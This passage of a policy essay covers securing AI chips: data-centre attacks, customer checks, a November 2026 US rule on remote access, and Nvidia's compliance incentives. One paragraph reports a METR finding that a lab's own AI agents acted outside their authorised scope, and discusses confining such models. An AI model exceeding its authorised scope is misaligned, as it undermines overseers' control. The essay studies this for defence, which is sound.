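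Amazon divides each cloud region into separate zones so that a fire or power cut in one leaves the others working. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the strikes put two of the three Emirati zones out of action, and that Iran confirmed it had targeted Amazon. According to the article, the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, considers the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a cloud company of that size.

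Hendrycks and colleagues had warned that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Iran was able to strike with drones, which are far cheaper. Air defences can stop some drones, but putting the chips out of reach would mean building underground. Hendrycks and colleagues say this takes three to five times as long as ordinary construction, and that the total cost for a leading AI project could reach several hundred billion dollars. They recommend building far from cities instead, which would protect city residents but not the chips.

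Destroying chips doesn't give them to terrorists, so attacks like this matter less for compute security in the narrow sense than for the companies and countries that rely on the chips. But they also create an opportunity for theft. After a strike, the walls may be open, the staff gone and the cameras broken, and an operator could report a whole hall of chips as destroyed while selling any that still work. Inspectors should therefore ask for the wreckage, or at least the serial numbers on it.

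### Intruders who never enter the building

A group that wants sixteen chips could also use them over the network without moving them. Criminals already break into cloud accounts to mine cryptocurrency at the owner's expense. The location check would not detect this because the chips would still be in the right place, and the activity could be hard to notice because sixteen chips are only 0.16 per cent of a 10,000-chip site. The best defence is probably to match every hour of chip use to a job that a known person approved, and to investigate any hours that don't match. RAND's security levels help because most of their measures concern passwords, software and monitoring.

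AI models that work inside the data centre are a newer problem. In August 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported on an incident in which a laboratory's own agents had acted outside their authorised scope. An agent can't physically steal a server, but it may hold valid passwords and be able to start work on thousands of chips, and it can't be vetted with a background check.

Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned or compromised model as a kind of insider. They think most defences against states would also help against such a model, though their first draft has no measures specifically for it. Under the draft, AI models could run research experiments only in confined areas with limited privileges, separate from the enclaves that hold the most sensitive weights. Two people would also have to approve critical operations, which helps only if they understand what they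 are approving.

### What walls can't stop

A large data centre could use guards, seals and frequent counts to make theft by outsiders or a single employee rare, at a small fraction of what its chips cost. These measures need less new technology than any other part of compute security. But they protect only the chips that reach the data centre, so they would have made little difference to the biggest smuggling cases. In the Super Micro case, according to prosecutors, the servers went from warehouses to China, and the customer helped to send them.

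Guarding a data centre also doesn't stop someone from renting a thousand of its chips under a false name. The renter never has to visit the building, and the operator's own staff will keep the machines running.

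## Controlling who rents computing power

Checking where AI chips are doesn't reveal who is renting them. A renter uploads code and data to a data centre, runs a job and downloads the results, so the chips never move. If a company in Shenzhen rents 1,000 chips in southern Malaysia, they still reply to a landmark server in Singapore within a few milliseconds, with genuine signatures and from the correct location. The replies would look the same if the customer were a Malaysian university, and an inspector who counted the servers would find none missing.

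Only the operator knows who is paying and how much they use, so controls on remote access depend mostly on operators checking their customers.

### Chinese developers in South-East Asia

For several years Chinese companies could apparently rent chips abroad that they couldn't lawfully buy. TIMEWELL, a Japanese company, traces this to a written answer from BIS in 2009, which said that providing computing capacity was not subject to its rules and that the provider didn't need to ask the customer's nationality. In October 2023 BIS barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) points out that this rule didn't expressly mention renting. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of AI chips.

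The Wall Street Journal described two cases in 2025. In one, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on about 300 servers their employer had rented there. If each server held eight H100s, there were about 2,400 chips in total. In the other, an Indonesian telecoms company paid roughly $100 million for 32 racks holding about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the Shanghai company INF Tech was to use. Megaspeed similarly rented computing power to Alibaba.

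BIS discouraged some of these rentals before it tried to stop them. In May 2025 it warned that supplying a cloud company that trains models for Chinese firms was a sign of possible weapons or military-intelligence use, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. Operators that saw no such use could continue renting to those firms.

### How a customer check works

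Suppose a start-up in Singapore asks to rent 1,000 H200s for six months. The operator first verifies the company's identity by asking for its registration papers, confirming who is signing and who is paying, and checking the names against the Entity List. At an assumed price of $3 per chip per hour, the contract is worth about $13 million, so a company with $2 million in the bank has to explain how it will pay the rest.

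The operator then traces the start-up's owners. If a Cayman Islands company owns the start-up and a Hangzhou company owns the Cayman company, the ultimate parent is Chinese. The operator should also find out where the senior managers work, because a registered address may be only a mailing address.

The operator can also easily tell how much computing power this order involves, because it has to reserve the chips anyway. It can work out from the invoice that the order is about enough to train Kimi K2.5.

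Once the job starts, the operator can monitor the pattern of use without reading the customer's files. It can measure power draw, traffic between servers and the amount of data going in and out, and see where people log in from. A large training run usually keeps its chips busy day and night for weeks, with heavy traffic between them. Chips running a finished model that answers the public's questions are busier when people are awake. If the start-up said it wanted to run a chatbot for Singaporean shops but its usage looks like a large training run, the operator can ask for an explanation.

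These measurements don't show what a model is for, or whether the renter is working for someone else. The operator has to ask about the renter's own customers and check the answers against contracts. If the contracts don't support the answers, the operator should refuse the order or suspend the account. It should also report the attempt, because the start-up could otherwise rent from another data centre.

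The result also depends on who does the checking. In January 2026 BIS set conditions for selling some AI chips to China itself. The recipient must screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access (Federal Register, 2026), so the US government relies on buyers in China to turn away Chinese customers.

### The rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 BIS released an interim final rule called "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors". It took effect three days later, though BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) sets out the rule's terms.

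A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing power to restricted companies. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in one of 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

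The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. The limit is therefore equivalent to 757 H100s or H200s, or 333 of the newer B200s. If the rented chips were H100s, as assumed earlier, the Malaysian rental was about three times the limit and the Indonesian one about seven times.

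WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's analysis, calls this limit notably low. It is low for a cloud company, but a customer with 757 H100s could still train Kimi K2.5 in just over seven months. WilmerHale's wording suggests that BIS counts the combined access of all restricted companies at a site. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the limit as applying to each company separately. The difference would decide whether a data centre with two unrelated Chinese customers, each using 500 H100s, needs a licence.

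A change of customer can also require a licence, even if the chips stay where they are. If a Thai data centre bought 2,000 H100s for local firms and later wanted to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese company, BIS would treat the change as a "transfer" within Thailand. The operator would need a licence first, even if it were American. Operators that were already renting above the limit to restricted companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue.

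Under the rule, BIS expects suppliers to obtain records of how a data centre checks its customers, including who owns those customers. If the data centre refuses to provide these records, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use unless the supplier can resolve the doubt. The rule also covers access through an intermediary. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that this includes a renter who trains or supplies models for a restricted company.

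"Commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose products or videos for users, are exempt if someone reports the arrangement to BIS. This exception will be hard to police because training a recommender may look much like training a language model from outside, and a renter can switch from one to the other in minutes.

The bigger gap is in the United States. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* explains that chips in an American data centre have never been exported, so the rule doesn't cover them. A Chinese company that loses access to chips in Malaysia could try to rent the same number in Virginia. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify foreign customers' identities and report some large training runs, but it hadn't finished that rule when the administration changed a year later.

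### Whether BIS has the authority

BIS relies on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it control exports, re-exports and transfers of goods, software and technology. It earlier advised that a company selling computing capacity does none of these, because it isn't "shipping or transmitting" anything controlled to the user.

The Remote Access Security Act would settle whether BIS can control remote access by letting the bureau require licences for it and punish violations. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) notes that the power would apply where use of an item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill will lapse unless the Senate passes it before this Congress ends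 on 3 January 2027.

BIS had itself lobbied for the bill, as WilmerHale points out, so it is awkward for the agency to argue now that it didn't need one. The part of the rule that covers new shipments is easier to defend, since BIS has long refused exports because of what the buyer plans to do with them. It is harder to argue that a Thai company "transfers" a chip when the chip stays in the rack and only the customer changes. An operator facing a penalty could raise that objection in court.

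BIS also says some of these rentals have been illegal since 2023. It interprets the phrase "for an entity" as having already covered data centres where a restricted company had remote use of more than half of the computing power. It has told violators to report themselves, but companies that relied on the earlier advice will probably be reluctant to.

BIS may be able to get most operators to comply without winning that argument. A data centre that wants next year's chips must buy them from a supplier that needs BIS's permission, and an operator that ignores the 90-day deadline risks restrictions on future exports, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). This threat is weak against an operator that already has all the chips it wants.

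### Splitting an order

Suppose a developer in Hangzhou wants 2,800 H100s and rents 700 from each of four unrelated companies, in Malaysia, Thailand, Japan and Norway. Each company provides about 11.1 million TPP, just below the limit, and has no other restricted customers. All four check the customer properly, find its Chinese parent and correctly conclude that they don't need a licence. Together they provide 44 million TPP, nearly four times the limit.

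The rule does add up computing power across "linked data centers", which work together as a unified whole and can be linked digitally. If the developer used all 2,800 chips for one training run, the four sites might count as linked, but each provider would see only encrypted traffic going to an outside address. If the developer ran separate experiments at each site, the sites probably wouldn't count as linked.

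A shared record would show how much computing power a company rents from all providers combined. Each month, every provider could report the registration number of each larger customer's ultimate parent, the total processing performance (TPP) rented, and the start and end dates. Whoever held the record would add up the entries for each parent. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has counted this way before, under a licence exception, now withdrawn, that limited each recipient to 26.9 million TPP a year from all exporters combined.

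Providers would have to report customers who rent far less than 12 million TPP. If they reported anyone renting at least 100 H100s, the Hangzhou developer would have to split its order among 29 providers to avoid being reported. It could also rent through shell companies with different declared owners. To catch that, providers would have to compare payment accounts and login addresses as well, which are more sensitive.

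Existing plans would show how many chips a data centre has, but not who rents them. The new rule requires monthly reports on chips sent to American-owned companies in five countries, and Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use.

### Cost, privacy and lost customers

Investigating a large customer costs little compared with what the customer pays. If lawyers charged $20,000 to trace the start-up's owners, that would be about 0.15 per cent of its $13 million contract. But the same investigation would cost far more than the $144 a student pays to rent one chip for a weekend. Providers could use an automatic identity check for small orders and save the full investigation for large ones.

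Privacy is a more serious objection. A supplier now has to collect information about its customers' customers, and a data centre may not want Nvidia to know who they are. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also develop their own models, so a rival that rents from them has reason to worry about anyone studying its power use. An independent auditor could check the customer list and give the supplier only a yes or no. The shared record could go to a government office that never passes it back to providers. Some foreign governments would probably object if the office belonged to the US government.

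Operators also fear that Chinese customers will go to clouds outside the United States. The rule limits this because it applies to the chip, whatever the cloud company's nationality, so a French or Malaysian operator with Nvidia chips faces the same limit as Amazon does abroad. An operator could escape the rule only by using chips that American law doesn't reach, such as Huawei's. Some customers will move to those, and American companies will lose the revenue. But if the aim is to keep the best chips away from those customers, this is partly the intended result.

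### A renter who wants sixteen chips

The new rule would do almost nothing to stop a small terrorist group. Sixteen H200s, enough to run Kimi K3, have a combined TPP of about 250,000, or 2 per cent of the limit. The group probably wouldn't be headquartered in an embargoed country either. Renting the chips at $3 an hour each would cost about $35,000 a month, far less than buying them.

Verifying customers' identities and requiring traceable payments would still stop people already on a sanctions list and help police find the renter after an attack. These checks wouldn't stop an attacker with a clean record and a registered company. His pattern of use wouldn't reveal his purpose either, because running a model to produce instructions for growing a pathogen draws about the same power as running one to write advertisements.

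Screening every small customer more closely would produce too many false alarms. Suppose 125,000 customers each rent sixteen chips, and ten of those customers are dangerous. A check that catches nine of the ten but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest would produce about 1,250 false alarms, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged customers would be dangerous.

A provider that runs the model itself and sells only the answers can use software to screen questions and refuse dangerous ones. A group can avoid that screening by renting bare chips and loading its own copy of an open-weight model. Providers could prevent this only by inspecting what customers run, which most have promised not to do.

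## Giving chip makers a reason to take part

Location checks, chip licences and records of first sales all need help from the chip's maker. A government can order the company to help, but a company that gains nothing from the order will probably lobby against it and then do the minimum. The 2025 claim therefore holds for companies only if tracking chips and turning away suspicious buyers leaves them no worse off than refusing would.

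### What it costs

Engineering is the smallest cost of taking part. Nvidia reported operating income of $77.5 billion for the quarter to 25 October 2026, or about $35 million an hour. At that rate, it earns enough to cover the largest landmark network's yearly cost of $12.5 million in 21 minutes, and enough to hire 500 compliance staff at $300,000 each in a little over four hours.

New hardware is more expensive than a firmware update, mainly because it could delay a launch and a firmware update would not. Nvidia's newest platform, Vera Rubin, brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of shipments, so a week's delay would hold up about $1.5 billion of sales, though most of those customers would probably wait.

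Nvidia worries more about what foreign customers will think. In its quarterly filing of August 2026, it warns investors that compulsory tracking or throttling could create vulnerabilities, expose the company to liability and put buyers off. Lawyers write such warnings partly to protect a company from its shareholders, so they tend to list every conceivable harm. But Nvidia also says that Beijing's public questions about the H20 chip, which followed mere proposals in Congress, had already discouraged customers from buying it.

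Nvidia also says in the same filing that its exclusion from China's data-centre market has helped competitors attract developers and customers. Fortune (2025) reported that Jensen Huang put the Chinese opportunity at $50 billion for that year. This lost business results from export controls and Beijing's own restrictions, though, not from tracking. A location check on a chip in Malaysia doesn't stop Nvidia from selling anything in Shenzhen. Tracking might even help Nvidia argue for looser controls, because officials have less reason to refuse a sale if they can see where the chips go.

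### What a refused sale costs

Suppose Nvidia refuses an order worth *V* because it suspects the buyer. If another customer is waiting, Nvidia sells the chips to that customer and loses only the premium *r* that the first buyer would have paid. If nobody is waiting, it loses its whole margin *m*:

cost = *rV* when demand exceeds supply

cost = *mV* when supply exceeds demand

Nvidia's gross margin was 74.8 per cent in the October quarter, so refusing a $1 billion order would cost it $748 million in gross profit if no other buyer wanted the chips. When demand exceeds supply, Nvidia could sell the chips to someone else and would lose only any premium the first buyer had offered, which at 5 per cent would be $50 million. Often there would be no premium to lose, because Nvidia sells mostly to server makers, which have no reason to pay it more when the final customer is dubious. In one of Epoch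 AI's cases, a dealer resold about $50 million of chips for $103 million, and the markup went to the dealer rather than Nvidia.

The November 2026 rule on remote access is a larger example. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that the investment bank Jefferies forecasts the rule might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. Nvidia's loss would depend on how many of the affected chips it can sell to other buyers. The table uses an assumed margin of 72 per cent, the low end of Nvidia's guidance for next year.

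| What happens to the chips | Cost if $44 billion of orders go | Cost if $62 billion go |
|---|---|---|
| All resold at the same price | Nothing | Nothing |
| All resold, but without a 5% premium | $2.2 billion | $3.1 billion |
| Half resold at the same price | $15.8 billion | $22.3 billion |
| None resold | $31.7 billion | $44.6 billion |

Nvidia expects to be in the first row. Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, told analysts on 17 November that "with demand far exceeding supply, we expect our performance to remain strong", according to NDTV Profit's *'Momentum Is Real'*. She had every reason to reassure investors, but Nvidia also raised its forecast of next year's growth from about 70 to 75 per cent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). It did so the day after BIS released the rule, so it is very unlikely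 to have expected the bottom row.

So supply is tight at present, and refusing a doubtful buyer is cheap.

### Chips that nobody else wants

That is true of Nvidia's newest chips, but not of every chip. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with American limits on exports to China, and few customers elsewhere wanted it. When the United States began to require a licence for it in April 2025, Nvidia (2025) took a $4.5 billion charge for unwanted stock and purchase commitments, and could not ship another $2.5 billion worth that quarter. AMD took a charge of about $800 million on a similar chip. Even during a boom, each charge was about a tenth of the company's revenue for that quarter.

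The H200 has had a similar problem. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that around 600,000 of them were in Hong Kong, waiting for permission to enter mainland China. At $30,000 each, they would be worth $18 billion. Whoever owns them has a strong motive not to check a new buyer too closely.

A general slump in demand would be worse. Tom's Hardware puts Nvidia's commitments to buy parts and manufacturing capacity at $390 billion, of which $203 billion falls in the next financial year. Nvidia would have to pay for those parts anyway, so refusing an order would cost it nearly the full price, not just the margin. Hindustan Times' *'We've got this'* says that Nvidia's shares had fallen partly because investors feared AI spending was about to slow. Those fears may be wrong, but governments would be unwise to rely on a motive that could vanish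 within a few quarters.

Scarcity also gives Nvidia a way to enforce its terms. A neocloud waiting for Vera Rubin servers will probably install a small tracking program if Nvidia requires it. For now, Nvidia could move customers that refuse to the back of the queue at no cost to itself, but in a slump those customers could threaten to leave. This is therefore a good time for governments that want tracking written into sales contracts to ask for it.

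### What a chip maker gets in return

The largest potential benefit for chip makers is access to markets that would otherwise be closed. At $30,000 each, the 70,000 Blackwell chips that the Commerce Department approved for G42 and Humain would bring in $2.1 billion. Nvidia would keep about $1.6 billion of that at its current margin.

But scarcity shrinks this benefit too. If Nvidia can sell every chip in Texas, permission to sell in Abu Dhabi is worth only whatever extra the Emirati buyer pays. Let *A* be the sales that tracking opens up, *L* the sales to doubtful buyers that it rules out, and *c* the cost of the tracking itself. Nvidia's net gain is then

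*m*(*A* − *L*) − *c* in a slack market, and *r*(*A* − *L*) − *c* in a tight one

Since *c* is tiny for Nvidia, the sign depends almost entirely on whether *A* is larger than *L*. A government can make *A* larger by granting licences only for chips that can be tracked. If it grants them regardless, *A* is zero and the company can only lose by taking part.

Protection against theft is worth less to a chip maker than to the chips' owner, who bears the loss. A data centre that loses two servers has to replace them, quite possibly with servers that also use Nvidia chips. However, Nvidia has started to finance its customers. Tom's Hardware reports $32 billion of agreements that entitle Nvidia to part of neoclouds' rental income, and guarantees that expose it to losses of up to $118 billion, mostly for one campus in Ohio. Kress said many neoclouds are growing faster than their balance sheets can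 support, according to IT Masters Mag's *Nvidia Q3 2027*. A company whose income depends on rented servers wants to know that the servers exist and are running, much as a car lender may want a tracker in the car. This gives Nvidia a commercial reason for location checks that it didn't have when it only sold chips, though the reason doesn't apply to customers who pay in full.

Fleet Intelligence also helps operators spot faulty chips, so honest customers have some reason to install it. A smuggler has none.

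Finally, Nvidia needs licences, so it needs officials to think well of it. Good security is only one way to achieve that. The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* reports that Nvidia donated $25 million towards President Trump's White House ballroom a couple of months before the administration allowed H200 sales to China. The timing doesn't establish that the gift influenced the decision, but a company that believes donations and lobbying work has less need to earn trust through inspections.

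### How Nvidia's position changed

Nvidia's record since 2025 is a reasonable test of whether these benefits are enough without a threat. In May 2025 Huang said there was no evidence of AI chip diversion, and pointed out that one of Nvidia's newest systems weighed nearly two tons. CNAS estimates that smugglers moved about 140,000 AI chips in 2024.

In a post that August called "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.", Nvidia argued that a built-in off switch would be a gift to hackers, but accepted optional software that the user controls. The location software it introduced in December 2025 was of this kind, so it was consistent with the company's earlier position. It was also the form of tracking that burdened Nvidia least, and it would catch almost no one.

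Over the same months Nvidia fought the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers priority over Chinese ones for advanced chips. The company said it never deprived American customers to serve the rest of the world. That is hard to reconcile with demand far exceeding supply, since a chip can go to only one customer. Nvidia's best defence is that American buyers mostly wanted newer chips than the ones it could sell in China, though making older chips also uses scarce memory. The Senate passed the measure in October 2025 as part of the annual defence bill, but the final version left it out. Hendrix records that Elizabeth Warren said at the 2026 hearing that Huang had "lobbied hard to kill those provisions".

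On 17 November 2026, the day after BIS released its remote-access rule, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips, such as the H200, to China. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* puts those sales at $2.4 billion in the previous quarter, about 2 per cent of revenue. Kress gave no reason, but Dilin Wu, an analyst at the broker Pepperstone, thought Nvidia was trying to reassure regulators.

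If so, it chose an inexpensive way to do it. The chips carried a 25 per cent tariff that Nvidia could not pass on to buyers. If the tariff took 25 cents of each dollar and the chips otherwise earned Nvidia's usual margin, the company made about $1.2 billion on them, or 1.5 per cent of its operating income for the quarter. Beijing also held up most of the deliveries.

On 30 November, Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for neoclouds outside the United States. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia tightens export controls ahead of CEO Jensen Huang’s Congress grilling* calls the announcement a major shift for Huang, who had long lobbied for light regulation. Nvidia also said it would support a law to give the remote-access rule a firmer legal basis, and it created the post of chief compliance officer, which will report to the chief executive and the board.

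The new post may have been overdue. According to lawmakers cited by The Korea Times, Huang had described Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, as responsible for export compliance, but Teter told them he was not in charge of it. Representative Brian Mast said afterwards that the company had probably had the controls of a video-game chip maker, according to KIOS. Mast is a critic and was summarising a closed session. But if neither executive thought compliance was his job, that would help explain how an order as large as Megaspeed's got through.

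Huang's testimony on 3 December reversed his earlier denial of diversion. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he still maintained Nvidia had complied with export controls. He also told the senators that "no company alone can stop smuggling". His claim about smuggling is true, but it doesn't explain why Nvidia waited until that week to require a tool it had offered for a year.

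### Commerce or fear

Demand for Nvidia's best chips already exceeded supply in late 2025, when the tool was optional. Refusing doubtful buyers therefore cost Nvidia little both before and after the tool became compulsory, so that cost can't explain the timing. Government pressure did change, as BIS issued its rule and the Justice Department sent fresh subpoenas, though a person familiar with the matter told KIOS that Nvidia is not viewed as a target. Huang also resigned on 12 November over an undisclosed relationship with a customer's executive, and the board reinstated him eleven days later. Nvidia made the tool compulsory the day before he faced House lawmakers.

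Nvidia's motive for dropping Megaspeed in June 2025 is less clear. The Commerce Department had asked for Nvidia's sales records a month earlier, but Huang, quoted in The Korea Times, said Nvidia's staff also got the impression that Megaspeed "didn't want us to look at all the boxes". A careful company might have cut off such a customer even without the department's request. Chips were scarce, so dropping Megaspeed cost Nvidia little, even though Megaspeed had bought billions of dollars' worth.

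The most likely explanation for Nvidia's actions in November is that the threat of law and scandal made it act, and scarcity made the concessions easier to make. Hendrycks could fairly answer that a legal threat is also an incentive. His claim would then hold, but only as a claim about what governments can make worthwhile, since a chip maker left alone would not have made these concessions by the end of 2026.

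Investors may have frightened Nvidia's managers more than regulators did. The company has about 24 billion shares and paid an average of $202 for those it bought back in early summer. At that price, a 1 per cent fall costs shareholders about $49 billion, far more than any fine BIS has imposed. The Korea Times reported that the shares fell more than 9 per cent between Huang's reinstatement on 23 November and the hearing. Nobody can say how much of that fall was due to worries about smuggling, since investors were also worried about AI spending and the company's leadership.

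Officials may also decide against a tough penalty for a company if they expect the fall in its share price to hurt millions of savers. Trump has acknowledged that concern about the stock market helped prompt his support for bringing Huang back.

### One company acting alone

A chip maker that introduces checks by itself risks losing sales to competitors. If Nvidia insists on tracking and AMD does not, a customer who dislikes tracking can buy from AMD. When supply exceeds demand, Nvidia could lose $748 million of margin on a $1 billion order. A smuggler can switch suppliers too, so Nvidia might lose the sale without keeping any computing power from him. A common rule would remove this risk because neither company could win sales by requiring less than the other.

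A common rule helps only if someone enforces it before the sellers who obey it lose patience. In 2020 the United States extended its restrictions on selling to Huawei, which applied to all three main makers of hard drives. Two of them stopped supplying Huawei and lost the business to the third, Seagate, which sold it about $1.1 billion worth of drives over the following year or so. BIS did not fine Seagate until April 2023.

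Nvidia's support for a law on remote access makes sense in this light. It has already promised to apply the BIS rule worldwide, so it would prefer its competitors to be bound as firmly. It also has a working tool, while smaller rivals might have to build their own. But an American law can't bind Huawei, and Nvidia said in its August filing that controls affect it disproportionately compared with companies whose chips fall outside them.

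The industry's public arguments follow its interests fairly closely. In January 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, AMD and Intel, objected that the Biden administration was rushing out its worldwide licensing rule without meaningful industry input, and that the rule would hand markets to competitors. The complaint about haste was reasonable, because the rule came out a week before a change of president. The warning about markets is also plausible, but it came from the companies that would lose the sales. On the other side, Microsoft and Amazon backed the GAIN AI Act, which would have given them higher priority in buying chips. Companies that sell tracking technology also sent a letter in June 2026, and a tracking mandate would bring them customers.

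Lawmakers should therefore ask for test results before they believe either side about feasibility, though either side could still be right. A published trial that located a few thousand chips and reported the errors in kilometres would be better evidence than more letters.

### Other companies, other motives

AMD has the most to gain from a rule that binds only Nvidia, and as the smaller seller, it would be hurt more by losing a customer. Intel sells few AI chips, so tracking them would cost it little, and the US government has owned about a tenth of the company since August 2025. Both companies also face pressure from lawsuits that Ukrainian civilians filed in Texas in December 2025, claiming that AMD, Intel and Texas Instruments had failed to keep their chips out of Russian weapons. The cases concern ordinary chips and may well fail, but if one succeeded, a chip maker could owe damages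 for diversion even where it owed no fine.

Google's incentives are the closest to what Hendrycks describes. Google mostly keeps its AI chips in its own data centres and rents them out, so it bears the loss if one is stolen. This helps explain why it already tracks them. Its interests will move closer to Nvidia's as it places more chips in other companies' buildings.

Server makers earn much less on each sale. Super Micro's gross margin was about 11 per cent in its 2025 financial year, so it would have made a gross profit of roughly $275 million on the $2.5 billion of servers that prosecutors say went to Company-1. The maximum civil fine on just the $510 million of servers that, according to the indictment, went to China would be $1.02 billion. Prosecutors have not charged the company, but with a possible fine so much larger than the profit, a server maker's owners seem to have good reason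 to check their customers, though salespeople with targets to meet may be less willing to do so.

### TSMC and Huawei

TSMC doesn't choose where the chips it makes end up, yet it was involved in what may be the largest leak. In October 2024 TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart, found silicon made by TSMC inside Huawei's Ascend 910B, a Chinese AI chip. TSMC says it has not supplied Huawei since September 2020. The design apparently matched one TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei.

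The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million of these pieces of silicon. Huawei's next model, the 910C, uses two of them, so TSMC had made enough for about a million AI chips. That is seven times CNAS's estimate of the number smuggled in 2024, though each Huawei chip is less powerful than an H100. Records of where Nvidia's chips went would not have shown this production.

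The case also fits the idea that a chip maker with spare capacity has less reason to turn buyers away. TSMC made the silicon on its 7-nanometre lines, which were short of work in 2023 after sales of phones and computers slumped. A large order from a new customer would have filled machines that otherwise stood idle, so TSMC would have lost most of the order's margin by refusing it. TSMC may simply have been deceived, but it had less reason to look closely than it would have had on its busiest lines.

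Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of at least $1 billion, or about four days of its 2024 revenue. BIS took a more useful step three months earlier by requiring foundries to treat an advanced chip as a restricted AI chip unless an approved designer ordered it or a trusted company has confirmed that it has too few transistors to be one. The rule also applies to TSMC's competitors, so none of them can win business by asking customers fewer questions.

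### What past penalties did

BIS has fined several companies in the industry since 2023, with very different results.

| Company | Year of penalty | What it sold, and to whom | Value of sales | Penalty | Penalty as a share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate | 2023 | Hard drives to Huawei | $1.1 billion | $300 million | 27% |
| GlobalFoundries | 2024 | Silicon wafers to an affiliate of the Chinese chip maker SMIC | $17.1 million | $0.5 million | 3% |
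| Cadence | 2025 | Chip-design software to a Chinese military university | $45 million | $140 million | 310% |
| Applied Materials | 2026 | Chip-making machines to SMIC | $126 million | $252 million | 200% |

Cadence's total includes criminal penalties, and GlobalFoundries paid little because it reported its own mistake. BIS said Seagate's fine was more than twice the profit it had made from the exports. But Seagate could pay over five years, and Applied Materials was fined several years after its shipments. Applied Materials' penalty was the legal maximum but equaled only about three days of its revenue.

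The maximum civil fine deters a seller only if the chance of being fined exceeds half the seller's margin. For a server maker with an 11 per cent margin, that chance must exceed 5.5 per cent. For Nvidia, it must exceed 37 per cent in a slack market, which no enforcement agency is likely to achieve, but only 2.5 per cent in a tight market where a suspect buyer pays 5 per cent extra. A fine that would be large enough today could therefore be far too small in a slump.

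Nvidia's risk of a fine is even lower because it usually sells to a server maker, which sells to someone else. Nvidia noted in its August filing that it has no physical control of its products after sale. An export fine normally falls on whoever broke the rules later in the supply chain, unless prosecutors can prove that Nvidia knew. To change Nvidia's incentives much, the law would have to make chip makers liable for ignoring warning signs.

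Companies fear losing supplies more than they fear fines. In April 2018 the United States barred American firms from selling to ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment that had broken a settlement over exports to Iran and North Korea. Within weeks ZTE said its main operations had stopped, and it paid $1 billion and replaced its board to get the ban lifted. The US government could hardly do anything similar to Nvidia, because most American AI companies depend on its chips. But Nvidia could immediately stop supplying any neocloud that won't say where its chips are.

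## Giving the United States a reason to enforce

Nvidia made its concessions of November 2026 under pressure from Washington, so they may not outlast that pressure. The US government is well placed to apply it, because American companies design nearly all the leading AI chips and US law still applies to those chips abroad. But the government loosened its controls three times between May 2025 and January 2026.

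The United States' main reason to be strict about chip exports is security. A chip that stays with its lawful owner can't help China's army or a terrorist group. But exports earn money, and a Chinese company that can't buy from Nvidia may buy from Huawei instead. The United States can also offer to lift a ban in talks with Beijing, and friendly countries resent being treated as likely smugglers.

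### A worldwide rule that lasted four months

The Biden administration published its AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, five days before it left office. The United States and 18 close allies could get chips with few limits, while China, Russia and other embargoed countries could get almost none. Each of the roughly 120 remaining countries, including Poland, Switzerland and India, was limited to 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, until the end of 2027. Operators that met strict security standards could get more. The rule's stated aim was to spread American AI to friendly countries while keeping chips and the most advanced model weights from adversaries.

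The rule gave a data centre in Warsaw a commercial reason to improve its security, since doing so would let it obtain chips beyond Poland's quota. The rule would also have required licences for many of the shipments that went to China through South-East Asia.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department said it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. It said the rule would have stifled American innovation with new paperwork and harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The complaint about allies was fair, because it is hard to see why Poland, a NATO member, should have had the same quota as countries with a record of chip diversion. But the government could have moved Poland to the top group and kept the rest of the rule. President Trump was in the Gulf that week announcing chip deals, which suggests that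 export revenue mattered too.

Commerce promised a replacement. Licences for the main South-East Asian routes followed only in November 2026, eighteen months later.

### From a ban to a quarter of the price

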